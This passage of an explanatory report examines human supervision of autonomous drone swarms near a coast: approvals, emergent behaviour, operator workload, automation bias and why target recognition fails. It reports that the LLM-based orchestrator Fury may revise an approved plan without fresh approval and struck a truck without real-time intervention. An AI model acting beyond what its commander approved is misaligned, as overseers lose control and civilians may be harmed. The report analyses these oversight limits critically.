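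An engineer could add a penalty to the bid of any drone that lacks the camera. With a ten-minute penalty, drone 3 would bid 16 instead of 6, but it would still win because no other drone is bidding. Allowing only drones with infrared cameras to bid works better here, because task A then stays open until a person decides what to do. But such a requirement protects only reasons that someone thought to state and that the software can record.

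Another option is to approve only drone 1, so that the approval lapses when another drone takes over. This accounts for any unstated reasons the operator had for approving drone 1, but the swarm needs a new approval whenever it loses a drone, possibly while the link is down. A sensible compromise would let drones exchange search tasks freely but require a new approval for an attack if the replacement has different sensors or weapons.

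### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that nobody specified for any single drone. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) simulated a simple case with 40 wheeled robots. An operator gave all of them the same heading, but each robot misjudged it by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot then averaged its heading with those of the neighbours it could sense within four metres. On a further command, robots moved away from neighbours less than 1.5 metres away and towards those more than three metres away.

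Robots that follow these rules and stay connected through their neighbours end up travelling together, even though none of the rules describes a flock. They may settle on a different direction from the one the operator gave, because the errors don't fully cancel out. The group can also split, and each part then settles on its own direction.

Even when a swarm's behaviour is emergent, an engineer with complete records can trace each drone's movement back to a rule and a sensor reading. But it is hard to predict what the swarm will do from the rules for one drone. In the bay, for example, one rule might send drones towards unidentified boats while another keeps the drones well apart. Together the two rules could put a ring of drones around a fishing boat, even though nobody wrote an instruction to surround it. The skipper might reasonably think an attack was starting.

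### Neglect benevolence: when waiting helps

Walker and colleagues used their simulated swarm to study neglect benevolence, the benefit of letting a swarm settle before giving it the next command. They asked 21 people to search a 100 by 100 metre field for 40 targets by directing the swarm. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could drive past a target without finding it.

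Each participant did the search under three conditions. In one, commands and reports travelled instantly. In another, each took 10 seconds to arrive, so the operator waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. The last had the same delay but added a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Average commands | Average targets found |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 19.9 |
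| Delay | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 |

With the delay, operators gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because each new heading brought back the robots' errors, which took several rounds of averaging to remove. But operators who had the delay and no prediction found the fewest targets. The experiment supports the claim that waiting steadies a swarm, but it does not show that waiting longer always improves the search. Participants also chose when to give commands, so the study did not directly test different waiting times.

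Some participants let the robots' headings settle before ordering them to adjust their spacing, which made the heading more accurate. Others adjusted the spacing early and covered more ground with a less accurate heading. Participants found about the same number of targets with either approach.

Later work looked at whether people can judge the right moment to intervene. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect occurs in a class of simplified mathematical models and gave a way to calculate the best time to intervene. They thought people had a limited ability to estimate that time and suggested automated help. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people could learn to come close to the best timing, and that displays showing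 the robots' progress towards agreement could help them.

Waiting for a swarm to settle is harder to accept when it is heading for the wrong boat. A stop command can avoid this wait if every drone obeys it directly. In the 2012 simulation, robots switched off their motors, although with the delay they did so ten seconds late. Redirecting a moving swarm to another boat still involves the wait, because the drones have to reorganise first.

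### Steering, tactics and goals

Steering one drone gives the operator precise influence over it, but takes up attention that the rest of the group may need.

Engineers can test selectable tactics, such as "search in a line" or "surround", beforehand, and operators can practise with them, but these tactics cover only situations the designers anticipated. An operator may also want to influence only part of the group. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared selecting particular robots with placing beacons in the environment in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, and noted that the two methods influence a swarm at different times and places.

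On 28 November 2025, the Taiwanese manufacturer Thunder Tiger demonstrated selectable tactics by controlling six SeaShark 680 drone boats from one station in Dapeng Bay. The boats could switch between V, lightning and line formations, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan firm tests swarm control of six unmanned vessels* (2025). The report also repeats the company's figure of 100 percent link stability under electromagnetic interference, but does not specify how strong the interference was.

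A commander can instead state a goal and let the software choose the tactics. This takes the least effort when the software interprets the goal correctly, but it also leaves the most room for misinterpretation.

### The drone-boat trial off Taiwan

Thunder Tiger returned to Dapeng Bay with the US company Shield AI on 29 July 2026 to test this approach. Focus Taiwan's *Thunder Tiger, Shield AI demonstrate mission autonomy software* (2026) is dated the same day, though some coverage appeared in August. TechRadar's *Hivemind AI software carries out first on-water 'swarming test' in Taiwan mission* describes the setting as "open water", but Quwa's *Taiwan’s Thunder Tiger Demonstrates Autonomous USV Teaming With Shield AI’s Hivemind* gives a test area of only about two square kilometres.

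Two boats, a SeaShark 600 and a larger SeaShark 800, ran Shield AI's Hivemind software. Majumdar describes the sequence in *Taiwan's Thunder Tiger demonstrates autonomous USV teaming*, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency. Hivemind divided the search area into two sectors and assigned one to each boat. One boat detected a vessel of interest, followed it and shared the detection. The other then took a calculated route to intercept the vessel, and together they escorted it out of the area. Quwa adds that the vessel had a crew and that the boats drove it off without human intervention.

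This fits the definition of a swarm because the boats shared information and divided the work. Quwa contrasts the trial with the November demonstration, which used more boats but in which a person chose the pattern. The trial was small, with two boats looking for one vessel. None of these accounts mentions a weapon, jamming or the loss of a boat, so the trial gives no evidence of how Hivemind would reassign tasks in a fight.

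The boats used radar, cameras and the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity and position, according to Shield AI (2026). A hostile crew can switch that broadcast off. Shield AI lists larger teams and operations on the open ocean as possible future work. One of its representatives told reporters that five boats using Hivemind could cover up to 8.3 times their combined search area, but Quwa's report gives no calculation for that figure. In September, Seapower Magazine's *Shield AI and Kraken Technology Group demonstrate Hivemind-enabled autonomous maritime teaming* (2026) carried a press release announcing another demonstration, this time with Kraken's K3 Scout boat, that was also successful by the companies' own account.

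### Fury and orders in plain language

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet by stating what the fleet should achieve. In January 2026 it opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software called Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that commanders should be able to specify effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of working through menus. Evaluators test the entries live and eliminate companies that fail a round. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department announced progress on 19 November but gave no results, which it plans to publish when the contest ends.

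Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, demonstrated its orchestrator, Fury, in February 2026. Fury uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Scout AI (2026) reports that a commander stated an objective for one ground vehicle and several aerial drones, and Fury wrote a plan and submitted it for the commander's approval. Fury then gave each vehicle a task in natural language, redirected the other vehicles when one drone identified the target, and reported the damage at the end.

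*AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, by Jacobs, gives more technical detail about what appears to be the same demonstration. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, delegated work to models about a tenth its size on the vehicles. The ground vehicle carried the drones to a release point, and one drone destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge.

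Scout AI says Fury kept a person "in the loop for supervision", while Jacobs reports that the strike took place without real-time human intervention. Both could be true if the commander approved the plan and then only watched. But Scout AI also says that Fury changes its plan as the situation changes, and does not specify in its announcement which changes need a new approval. The drones could therefore carry out a plan that differs from the one the commander approved. Scout AI also claims that Fury works with degraded communications, but its announcement includes no test results to support this. Jacobs reports that Scout AI expected Fury to need at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy.

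### Where a language model can misread an order

Interpreting broad orders was a known problem before Fury. In 2021 the US colonel George Dougherty listed it among the technical challenges for groups of armed drones in his slides *Control of the Atmospheric Littoral*. The title refers to the air just above the ground, not to the coast. Language models accept a much wider range of orders than a menu does, which creates more ways to misunderstand an order.

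*An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* reports that Scout AI has used the order "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation". The software has to decide which airfield the commander means and whether to measure the distance from the runway or the fence. There may be two blue trucks, or the intended one may have left and another parked in its place. An infrared camera records heat, so it cannot confirm that a truck is blue.

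Ordinary military verbs are ambiguous too. "Clear the bay" could mean searching it, removing mines or driving out every boat. "Cover the beach" could mean watching it or being ready to fire on it. A human subordinate who attended the briefing would probably know which was meant, or ask. A language model can produce a plausible interpretation without signalling any doubt. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* raises the concern that such software could invent plans detached from reality and insist on carrying them out.

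Part of a correctly interpreted order can still be lost when one program passes it to another. Suppose the commander adds "unless people are nearby". The large model might leave out those words when it gives a drone its task. The condition could also be lost when Fury converts the task into structured instructions for each vehicle's existing software. If that software has fields for coordinates and speed but none for people nearby, the instruction can't include the condition. The drone would receive a valid instruction and might report no error.

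These examples describe possible failures, and Scout AI's announcement gives no figures for how often Fury misreads an order. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, supports using AI in defence but says it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably.

Asking the commander to approve the plan helps only if the display shows the misreading. A plan that repeats the words "blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield" will look right to the person who wrote them. A map with the point marked, a current picture of the truck and a list of the limits attached to each drone's task would make a mistake easier to spot. A fixed rule that locks each drone's weapon outside the bay would work however the model phrases the task, but it cannot detect when the model has chosen the wrong boat inside the bay.

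## How many drones can one person supervise?

A supervisor who checks an intended target may notice that the software has picked the wrong boat. But checking takes time, and more drones usually mean more targets to check. The number of drones one person can manage therefore depends heavily on whether that person only directs them or also checks their targets.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working again.

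Suppose a robot can safely go 60 seconds without attention and each interaction takes 15 seconds. One full cycle lasts 75 seconds, and the operator spends 15 of them, or a fifth, on that robot. An operator who gives each robot a fifth of their time can handle five:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time
= neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1
= 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5

The "plus one" is the robot the operator is dealing with while the other four work alone.

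Doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds raises the fan-out to nine, and so does halving the interaction time. But a higher fan-out is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This does not help if the robot has to arrive quickly. Neglect time also falls in more difficult surroundings, so a boat that can operate unattended for minutes in open water may need help much sooner among beach obstacles.

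Researchers can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. They can also give a person more robots than anyone could use and count how many are working effectively at any moment. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, later restated the formula in terms of a robot's activity time and explained how to measure it.

### Switching, waiting and simultaneous trouble

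The calculation above counts only the 15 seconds spent on each robot. But an operator also has to choose which robot to help next and work out what has happened to it since they last helped it. If that takes five seconds, each interaction lasts 20 seconds and the fan-out drops from five to four. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining context is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Regaining context gets harder as robots are added, and harder still in a mixed group, because the operator must also remember what each type can do.

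The formula also assumes that the robots need help one after another, on a fixed schedule. If their neglect and interaction times instead vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives a worse result. On average, about 3.2 of the five robots are working, 0.8 are with the operator and one is waiting. A robot that needs help waits about 19 seconds for it. The operator is still idle about a fifth of the time, when all five robots are working.

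Even that model assumes that the robots get into trouble independently. In a swarm, jamming, a gust of wind or a software fault can affect every drone at once. If five drones need help at the same moment, the last one waits a minute for the operator, and if 40 do, the last one waits nearly ten minutes.

Software can help by choosing which robot the operator sees next. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to choosing which security camera to show a guard. Showing each camera in turn takes no effort, but a fast intruder may slip past. Showing the camera with the most movement works better, except in a storm, when the guard sees only waving trees.

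### Forty drones and four contacts a minute

Commanding a swarm as one unit avoids much of this work. Ordering 40 drones to search the northern half of a bay takes no longer than ordering four, because the software divides up the task. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, reports that operators' workload was highest when they steered robots manually, and that it could stay constant as the swarm grew when they used control methods designed for groups.

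Checking targets is different because each drone can find its own contacts. Suppose 40 drones are searching the bay and each flags one possible armed boat every ten minutes. That makes four boats a minute, and if a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, there are 80 seconds of checking to do every minute.

The swarm proposes four contacts a minute and the operator can check only three, so the backlog grows by one a minute. By the end of the 30-minute authorisation, 30 of the 120 proposed contacts are still waiting. A contact proposed then would wait ten minutes to be checked, by which time the boat might have surrendered or moved in among the fishing fleet.

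Thirty drones would produce 60 seconds of work a minute, leaving no time for a difficult case or a burst of new contacts. With 24 drones, the operator would have 12 seconds a minute to spare. These limits depend on the assumed rates. If each drone proposed only one contact an hour, one person could check all the contacts from 40 drones in about 13 seconds a minute. An operator who could easily supervise a swarm off an empty beach could therefore be unable to supervise the same swarm outside a fishing harbour.

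A commander could deal with the backlog by adding a second person. Each would then have 40 seconds of work a minute, but they might apply different standards to similar boats and would have to agree who was checking what. The landing force would also have to find room and secure communications links for the extra person, whose presence would reduce the saving in personnel that made the swarm attractive.

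Filtering reduces the number of contacts that reach a person. If the software dropped the half it rated least likely to be armed boats, one operator could keep up. Some of the dropped boats might be armed, though, and nobody would see the mistake. A safer filter merges reports of the same boat from several drones. But if it mistakenly merges reports of two different boats, a person who has checked one may unknowingly approve an attack on both.

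The operator could also approve contacts in groups. Reviewing four boats together in 40 seconds, instead of 20 seconds each, would halve the review time. But the operator might then approve a fishing boat along with the three armed boats around it. As the groups get larger, this gets closer to a bounded authorisation, in which nobody examines each boat.

### A single commander in the OFFSET exercises

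The best field evidence on directing a large swarm comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that tested swarms of air and ground robots at military training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team's commanders during the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They conclude emphatically that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

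The commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw the swarm on a three-dimensional model of the town. Most orders were either parts of a plan prepared in advance or ready-made tactics, such as surveying a building. The software could choose suitable vehicles for each tactic, and the vehicles planned their own routes. In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these tactics to the plays an American football quarterback selects and adjusts. Drones with low batteries could request replacements without involving the commander. This design lengthened the neglect time in the fan-out formula and spread each interaction over many vehicles.

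Adams and colleagues collected data from two commanders over 12 shifts. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and software used these to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

About 3 percent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) showed overload. The longest continuous stretch of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day of high winds and repeated network failures. On a day when distinguished visitors were watching, 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload, compared with about 5 percent afterwards. The commander had hurried to get as many vehicles moving as possible, and many blocked each other's routes.

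Workload tended to rise when a commander had to pick individual vehicles. One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software mixed real and simulated drones. The commander had to select the simulated ones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. So a swarm that is easy to command as a group can become very demanding when the operator stops trusting the software to assign tasks.

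There are several reasons for caution about the headline result:

- Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. A newly trained officer might do worse.
- On the main test days the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. Rain moved four of the 12 shifts to a hotel conference room, where the whole swarm was simulated.
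- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with average values from a model. They could not measure the kind of effort that matters most when a person studies images.

The commander did not work alone. Colleagues changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the software that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles in an OFFSET team: swarm commander, swarm operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support staff. That team's commander set the objectives and did not directly command the swarm. Some of these people were needed only because of the short battery lives and safety rules of an experiment, but a swarm launched from ships would also need people to maintain and recover it.

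For one shift, Adams's team tried two commanders, each responsible for half the area. The researchers measured one commander's workload and found no overload, and they think the clear division of the area helped. But neither commander could see the other's orders until the software issued them, and they had to talk to each other when both sent drones to the same side of the town. Technical problems also kept many vehicles from flying, so the shift is weak evidence that a second commander prevents overload.

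### Completing a mission without judging a target

The OFFSET commanders completed missions, but they rarely had to decide what a target was. DARPA represented enemies, civilians, explosives and other objects with AprilTags, which are printed square codes similar to QR codes. When a drone read a tag, its software looked up the tag's number in a table to identify what it represented. A drone could miss a tag, but it did not have to recognize objects by their appearance, such as telling a gun from a rack of fishing rods.

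The exercise therefore shows that a well-trained person can direct a search by about a hundred vehicles, but it gives no estimate of how many targets that person could judge correctly. A swarm could complete its mission by sinking every armed boat in the bay and also sink three fishing boats. To measure judgement, researchers would have to record how often the operator approved an attack on a civilian boat and how often they rejected a real target. Adams calls the result a first step towards larger deployments, and her examples of future uses are deliveries and fighting wildfires.

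Newer research leaves the same gap. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 people online, 16 in one experiment and 18 in another. Each participant watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. During each clip one drone disappeared, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

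Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, participants tended to report at least as much workload as people who had watched the smaller swarm throughout. When it rose slightly, they tended to report no more workload than people who had watched the larger swarm throughout. When the number changed by eight or more, this workload pattern faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

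If these results apply to real operations, an operator may be least reliable just after a large group of reinforcements joins the swarm. Losing a few drones may also help the operator less than a planner expects. The differences were modest and the samples small, and nobody in the experiment had to direct a drone or identify a target. Hunt and colleagues accept that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, and suggest that future studies look at assigning tasks and dealing with unexpected problems.

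### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. It can lead people to approve a wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the machine did not point it out. Laboratory experiments in other fields, including simulated flying and medical diagnosis, have found both kinds of error. Analysts often cite the US Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 as an example of automation bias.

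This bias could hide the backlog in the bay. Suppose 12 of the 120 proposed contacts are fishing boats that the software has wrongly labelled as armed. An operator who glances at each label for five seconds and approves it is busy for only 20 seconds of each minute. No queue builds up and the operator's heart rate may stay low, but all 12 fishing boats are approved as targets. An operator who checked each contact properly would fall behind and might appear less capable.

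A low workload does not show that operators are supervising well. Neither Adams and colleagues nor Hunt and colleagues tested whether people would reject a wrong recommendation, so their results cannot show how strong automation bias would be among people supervising a swarm. A useful experiment would mix known errors into the software's recommendations and count how many the operators caught. It would vary the number of drones and the time available, and include a group that saw the same images without the software's labels.

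Trust also affects the fan-out estimate. Olsen and Goodrich found that people intervene sooner when they don't trust a robot, which shortens its neglect time and lowers the fan-out. More trust raises the fan-out, but if that trust is misplaced, the increase comes from people failing to intervene when they should.

### The ratios claimed for Atlas and Ukraine's swarms

Chinese state media broadcast a demonstration of the Atlas drone swarm on 25 March 2026. EurAsian Times (2026), drawing on the state newspaper Global Times, reports that one launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and one command vehicle can control up to 96. Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) gives the same figures, but they also come from state media, so it is not independent confirmation.

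Ninety-six drones per command vehicle doesn't necessarily mean 96 per person, since a vehicle can carry several operators. The state broadcaster CCTV said that a single person controlled the fleet, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. Even if one person did steer the whole fleet, that is little evidence that one person could check its targets. The demonstration had only three, which looked similar, and Atlas reportedly identified the command vehicle among them on its own. One person could check three targets in a minute, however many drones were flying. At the rates assumed for the bay, 96 drones would require 192 seconds of checking per minute, which would take at least four people. One correct choice among three is also weak evidence of accurate recognition, because a random guess would succeed a third of the time.

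The figures from Ukraine are much smaller but come from combat. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported in September on swarms using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, as summarised in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025). A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight at once, and tests had involved up to 25. Swarmer was preparing a test with 100.

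Each operation needs a planner, a navigator and an operator, compared with nine people without the software. A crew of three supervising three drones is still only one drone per person, and with eight drones it is fewer than three per person. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) repeats the crew figures and adds a claim by Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, that Ukrainian forces had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software, but it does not specify how many involved a swarm.

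In a typical attack, one drone scouts and finds the target, and the others decide among themselves when to drop their bombs. Accounts are less clear about when the operator approves the attack. The Decoder reports that the operator authorises it once the swarm has identified a target, which would give a person a chance to check the target. Cherevko's summary of Kupriienko's description could also mean that the operator orders the drones in advance to attack whatever target they find in the search area. In that case, the crew could manage more drones only because nobody checks the target.

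Other reports give less detail for calculating how many drones one person can supervise. According to Lawfare, an anonymous Ukrainian official told Reuters that long-range strikes inside Russia sometimes involve swarms of up to 20 drones, with human oversight, but the account gives no crew size. The Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

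Network capacity and price can also limit these swarms. At one stage Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network, and their higher price may restrict how many Ukraine buys. Supervising them in their use on land is also easier than it would be on a busy coast. The quadcopters can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line, where an operator is unlikely to find civilians. A crew checking boats in a bay full of fishermen would probably need more time for each target and so could supervise fewer drones.

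## Why might a swarm misidentify targets near the shore?

Near a coast, a swarm's software often has to identify boats from small, partly hidden shapes against waves, rocks and harbour lights. An operator checking the proposed targets sees only the boats that the software has found and labelled. Some of its mistakes will be obvious on the screen, but others will appear with a clear picture and a high confidence score.

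### From a camera image to a proposed attack

Suppose a drone's camera passes over a fishing boat in the bay. Recognition then typically takes five steps:

1. **Detection.** Software finds a patch of the image that may contain a vessel and draws a box around it.
2. **Tracking.** It links the boxes in successive images, so that the swarm treats them as one moving boat.
3. **Classification.** A trained network scores the boat against the types it has learned, for example 0.7 for "armed boat" and 0.3 for "fishing boat".
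4. **Combination.** The swarm merges this report with reports from other drones.
5. **Threshold.** If the combined score passes a set limit, the software proposes an attack or, in an autonomous weapon system, starts one.

An early error affects the later steps. If the box around a boat also includes a crane on the quay behind it, the crane can look like a long gun barrel on the boat's deck when the network labels the image. The score can also mislead people, because a boat that scores 0.7 does not necessarily have a 70 percent chance of being armed.

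### How waves, glare and clutter cause errors

Image networks have trouble detecting small boats because they repeatedly shrink an image to pick out larger patterns, which can erase a boat only a few pixels wide. A network's early layers still contain the boat, but they also respond to water texture, reflections and rain. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of sensing for boats, describes both problems and adds that fog and overlap with the shoreline blur a vessel's outline. Infrared cameras help in the dark, but *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists ripples, clouds and wakes as causes of false and missed detections at sea.

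Tracking fails when a boat keeps disappearing from view. Each drone typically predicts where an object should be next and matches that prediction with the nearest new detection within a set distance, as in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (Ahmed and Frémont, 2026). If a swell hides a boat for too long, the software treats it as a new contact when it reappears. If an armed boat and a fishing boat cross while spray hides them, the software may swap their tracks and label the fishing boat as armed.

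A classifier can also mislabel a boat that it sees clearly. Many classifiers must choose from a fixed list, so an unfamiliar wooden ferry gets the label of whatever it most resembles. They may also rely heavily on one part of a vessel. *HullProbe* (2026) reports that replacing one part of a ship in an image with a part from another ship changed the label in 44 percent of cases on one set of images and 25 percent on another, although the second test used only 48 ships. A decoy exploits the same weakness, because a wooden gun on a raft may be enough to produce the label "armed boat".

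In haze, a real armed boat may score too low to pass the threshold. A commander could lower the threshold to catch it, but more fishing boats would then pass too.

### False ship-tracking signals

Besides cameras, a swarm can use ships' Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts, as the boats in the trial off Taiwan did, but these can be badly wrong. During the 2026 war with Iran, supertankers in the Strait of Hormuz appeared to circle over dry land and container ships to drift through a nuclear power plant, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Interference with satellite navigation had caused the ships to broadcast false positions, which can happen even when crews are not trying to deceive anyone. Schuler (2026) reported in *Electronic Fog of War* that such interference also created straight tracks towards the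 strait that no ship had followed.

Some crews falsify their ship's AIS signal themselves. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) compared a tanker's broadcast position with a satellite image and found no vessel there. Other crews use the identity numbers of scrapped tankers or of ships still in service, as Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* describes. Seatrade Maritime's *The rise of AIS 'trolling' in the Strait of Hormuz* reports invented ships with names such as "Jersey Devil 404", for which it found no practical motive.

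A false signal could send a drone to empty water or give a warship the identity of a ferry. Software can look for impossible jumps in a ship's reported position. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) presents a tool that flags a jump only when several ships make similar ones, because a single ship's jump is more likely to be a data fault. A drone can also compare the broadcast with its camera image. But *Multi-Modal Graph Neural Network-Inspired Vessel Identification and Tracking for UAV-Based Maritime Surveillance* (2026) notes that haze, low light and glare make small distant craft nearly indistinguishable. The image may therefore not reveal that a broadcast is false.

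A missing signal is not a reliable warning sign either, because small craft often have no duty to carry a transmitter. A rule that treated silent boats as suspicious could flag most of a fishing fleet. The same interference can also cause a drone to miscalculate its own position. It would then misplace the boats it detects, and might report a boat outside the authorised area as inside it.

### Fishing boats, ferries, evacuees and friendly landing craft

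Fishing boats carry poles, winches and other gear that can look like weapons on camera, and they may wait in one place or move in groups. According to *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), Houthi forces in Yemen have used fishing boats as camouflage for explosive drone boats in the Red Sea, and boats in these attacks have carried dummies that look like a crew. These attacks give navies more reason to suspect real fishermen.

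A fast ferry is easier to recognise, but it can seem to be attacking because it heads straight for a port at speed. Evacuees may leave in any craft they can find, including a military launch, and an overloaded boat has an unusual outline. If they flee at full speed towards the landing force's ships, their course looks like an attack run. People in the water are even harder to see because only their heads may show.

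A swarm might mistake friendly landing craft for enemy ones because both carry armed people towards a beach, and the two sides may use similar boats. The classifier might correctly label a boat as a landing craft but fail to identify which side it belongs to. A radio signal can identify a friendly craft, but jamming can block it.

A swarm that classified every vessel type correctly could still select an unlawful target. The law gives special protection to shipwrecked people and many coastal fishing boats, and a vessel can gain or lose protection because of what the people aboard do. A fishing crew that reports ship positions to the enemy may look like any other crew, and a patrol boat looks much the same just before and after its crew decides to surrender.

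### Why half of the alarms could be false

Suppose the swarm examines 200 boats, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier flags 95 percent of the hostile boats and 5 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 hostile boats (95 percent of 10) and 9.5 harmless ones (5 percent of 190). Half of its 19 alarms are therefore false positives, or harmless boats wrongly classified as lawful targets, even though it classifies 95 percent of all boats correctly.

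Many of the alarms are false because harmless boats outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1. If 100 of the 200 contacts were hostile, only 5 percent of the alarms would be false, compared with 84 percent if only two were hostile. A test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless boats would therefore make the classifier look much safer than it would be near a fishing harbour.

A stricter threshold might reduce the detection rate to 80 percent and the false-alarm rate to 1 percent. The swarm would then flag eight hostile boats and about two harmless ones, so roughly 19 percent of its alarms would be false. But it would miss two hostile boats, compared with an average of 0.5 at the looser threshold.

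Asking several drones to vote can do better. Suppose three drones examine every contact and err independently, so that one drone's mistake says nothing about whether the others are wrong. The result depends on how many must agree:

| Rule for an alarm | Hostile boats flagged | Harmless boats flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone alone | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| Any one of three | 10.0 | 27.1 | 73% |
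| At least two of three | 9.9 | 1.4 | 12% |
| All three | 8.6 | 0.02 | 0.3% |

Under the majority rule, the chance that at least two drones wrongly flag a given harmless boat is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. That gives about 1.4 false alarms among 190 harmless boats. The same calculation with 0.95 and 0.05 swapped gives a 99.3 percent chance of flagging a hostile boat.

Repeated looks raise the risk of misidentification if a single alarm is enough to classify a boat as a target. If each look at a fishing boat carries an independent 5 percent risk of a false alarm, ten looks carry a 40 percent chance of at least one.

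### When three drones make the same mistake

It is hard to ensure that the drones' errors are independent. Drones that share software, training data or sensor data can make the same mistake, which is called correlated error. If all three drones make identical errors, voting does not help, because they flag the same 9.5 harmless boats and half of the alarms are again false.

Drones with the same model and training data usually fall between these extremes. If one copy of the network mistakes a rack of fishing rods on a boat for a gun, the others probably will too. But each drone sees the boat from its own angle and distance, and glare that blinds one may not affect another. Suppose the drones give identical answers on a fifth of the contacts and err independently on the rest. With a majority vote, about 23 percent of alarms would be false, nearly twice the share if the drones always erred independently.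 If they gave identical answers on half of the contacts, about 36 percent of alarms would be false.

Some of the clearest measurements of shared errors come from language models, which are only an analogy for drones that recognise boats. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote got some of these wrong because too many of the other models shared the same wrong answer. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong.

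A swarm could reduce misidentification by carrying different networks, trained on different images, and by combining cameras with radar, which glare does not affect. This would mean more equipment to maintain and more software to test.

Shared reports create a separate problem, because the swarm may count one observation several times. Before any report, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 19. The classifier is 19 times as likely to flag a hostile boat as a harmless one (95 percent against 5 percent), so one alarm makes the odds even. If a second drone relays that alarm and the software treats it as new evidence, the calculated odds rise to 19 to 1. Another relay raises them to 361 to 1, a probability of 99.7 percent, although only one drone has seen the boat.

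In practice, the overlap between reports is less obvious than in a simple relay. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that reports can also overlap because they use the same map or because one already includes measurements from another. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a paper on search by groups of robots, describes methods that give more weight to confident estimates. These methods could let one drone that is confident but wrong outweigh two that are correct but unsure.

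Engineers can combine position estimates cautiously with a method called covariance intersection. Suppose two drones each estimate a boat's position with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 1. If their errors were independent, combining the estimates would halve the variance to 0.5. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains that if one estimate is a copy of the other, it adds nothing. Covariance intersection does not assume independence, and in this simple case it leaves the variance at 1.

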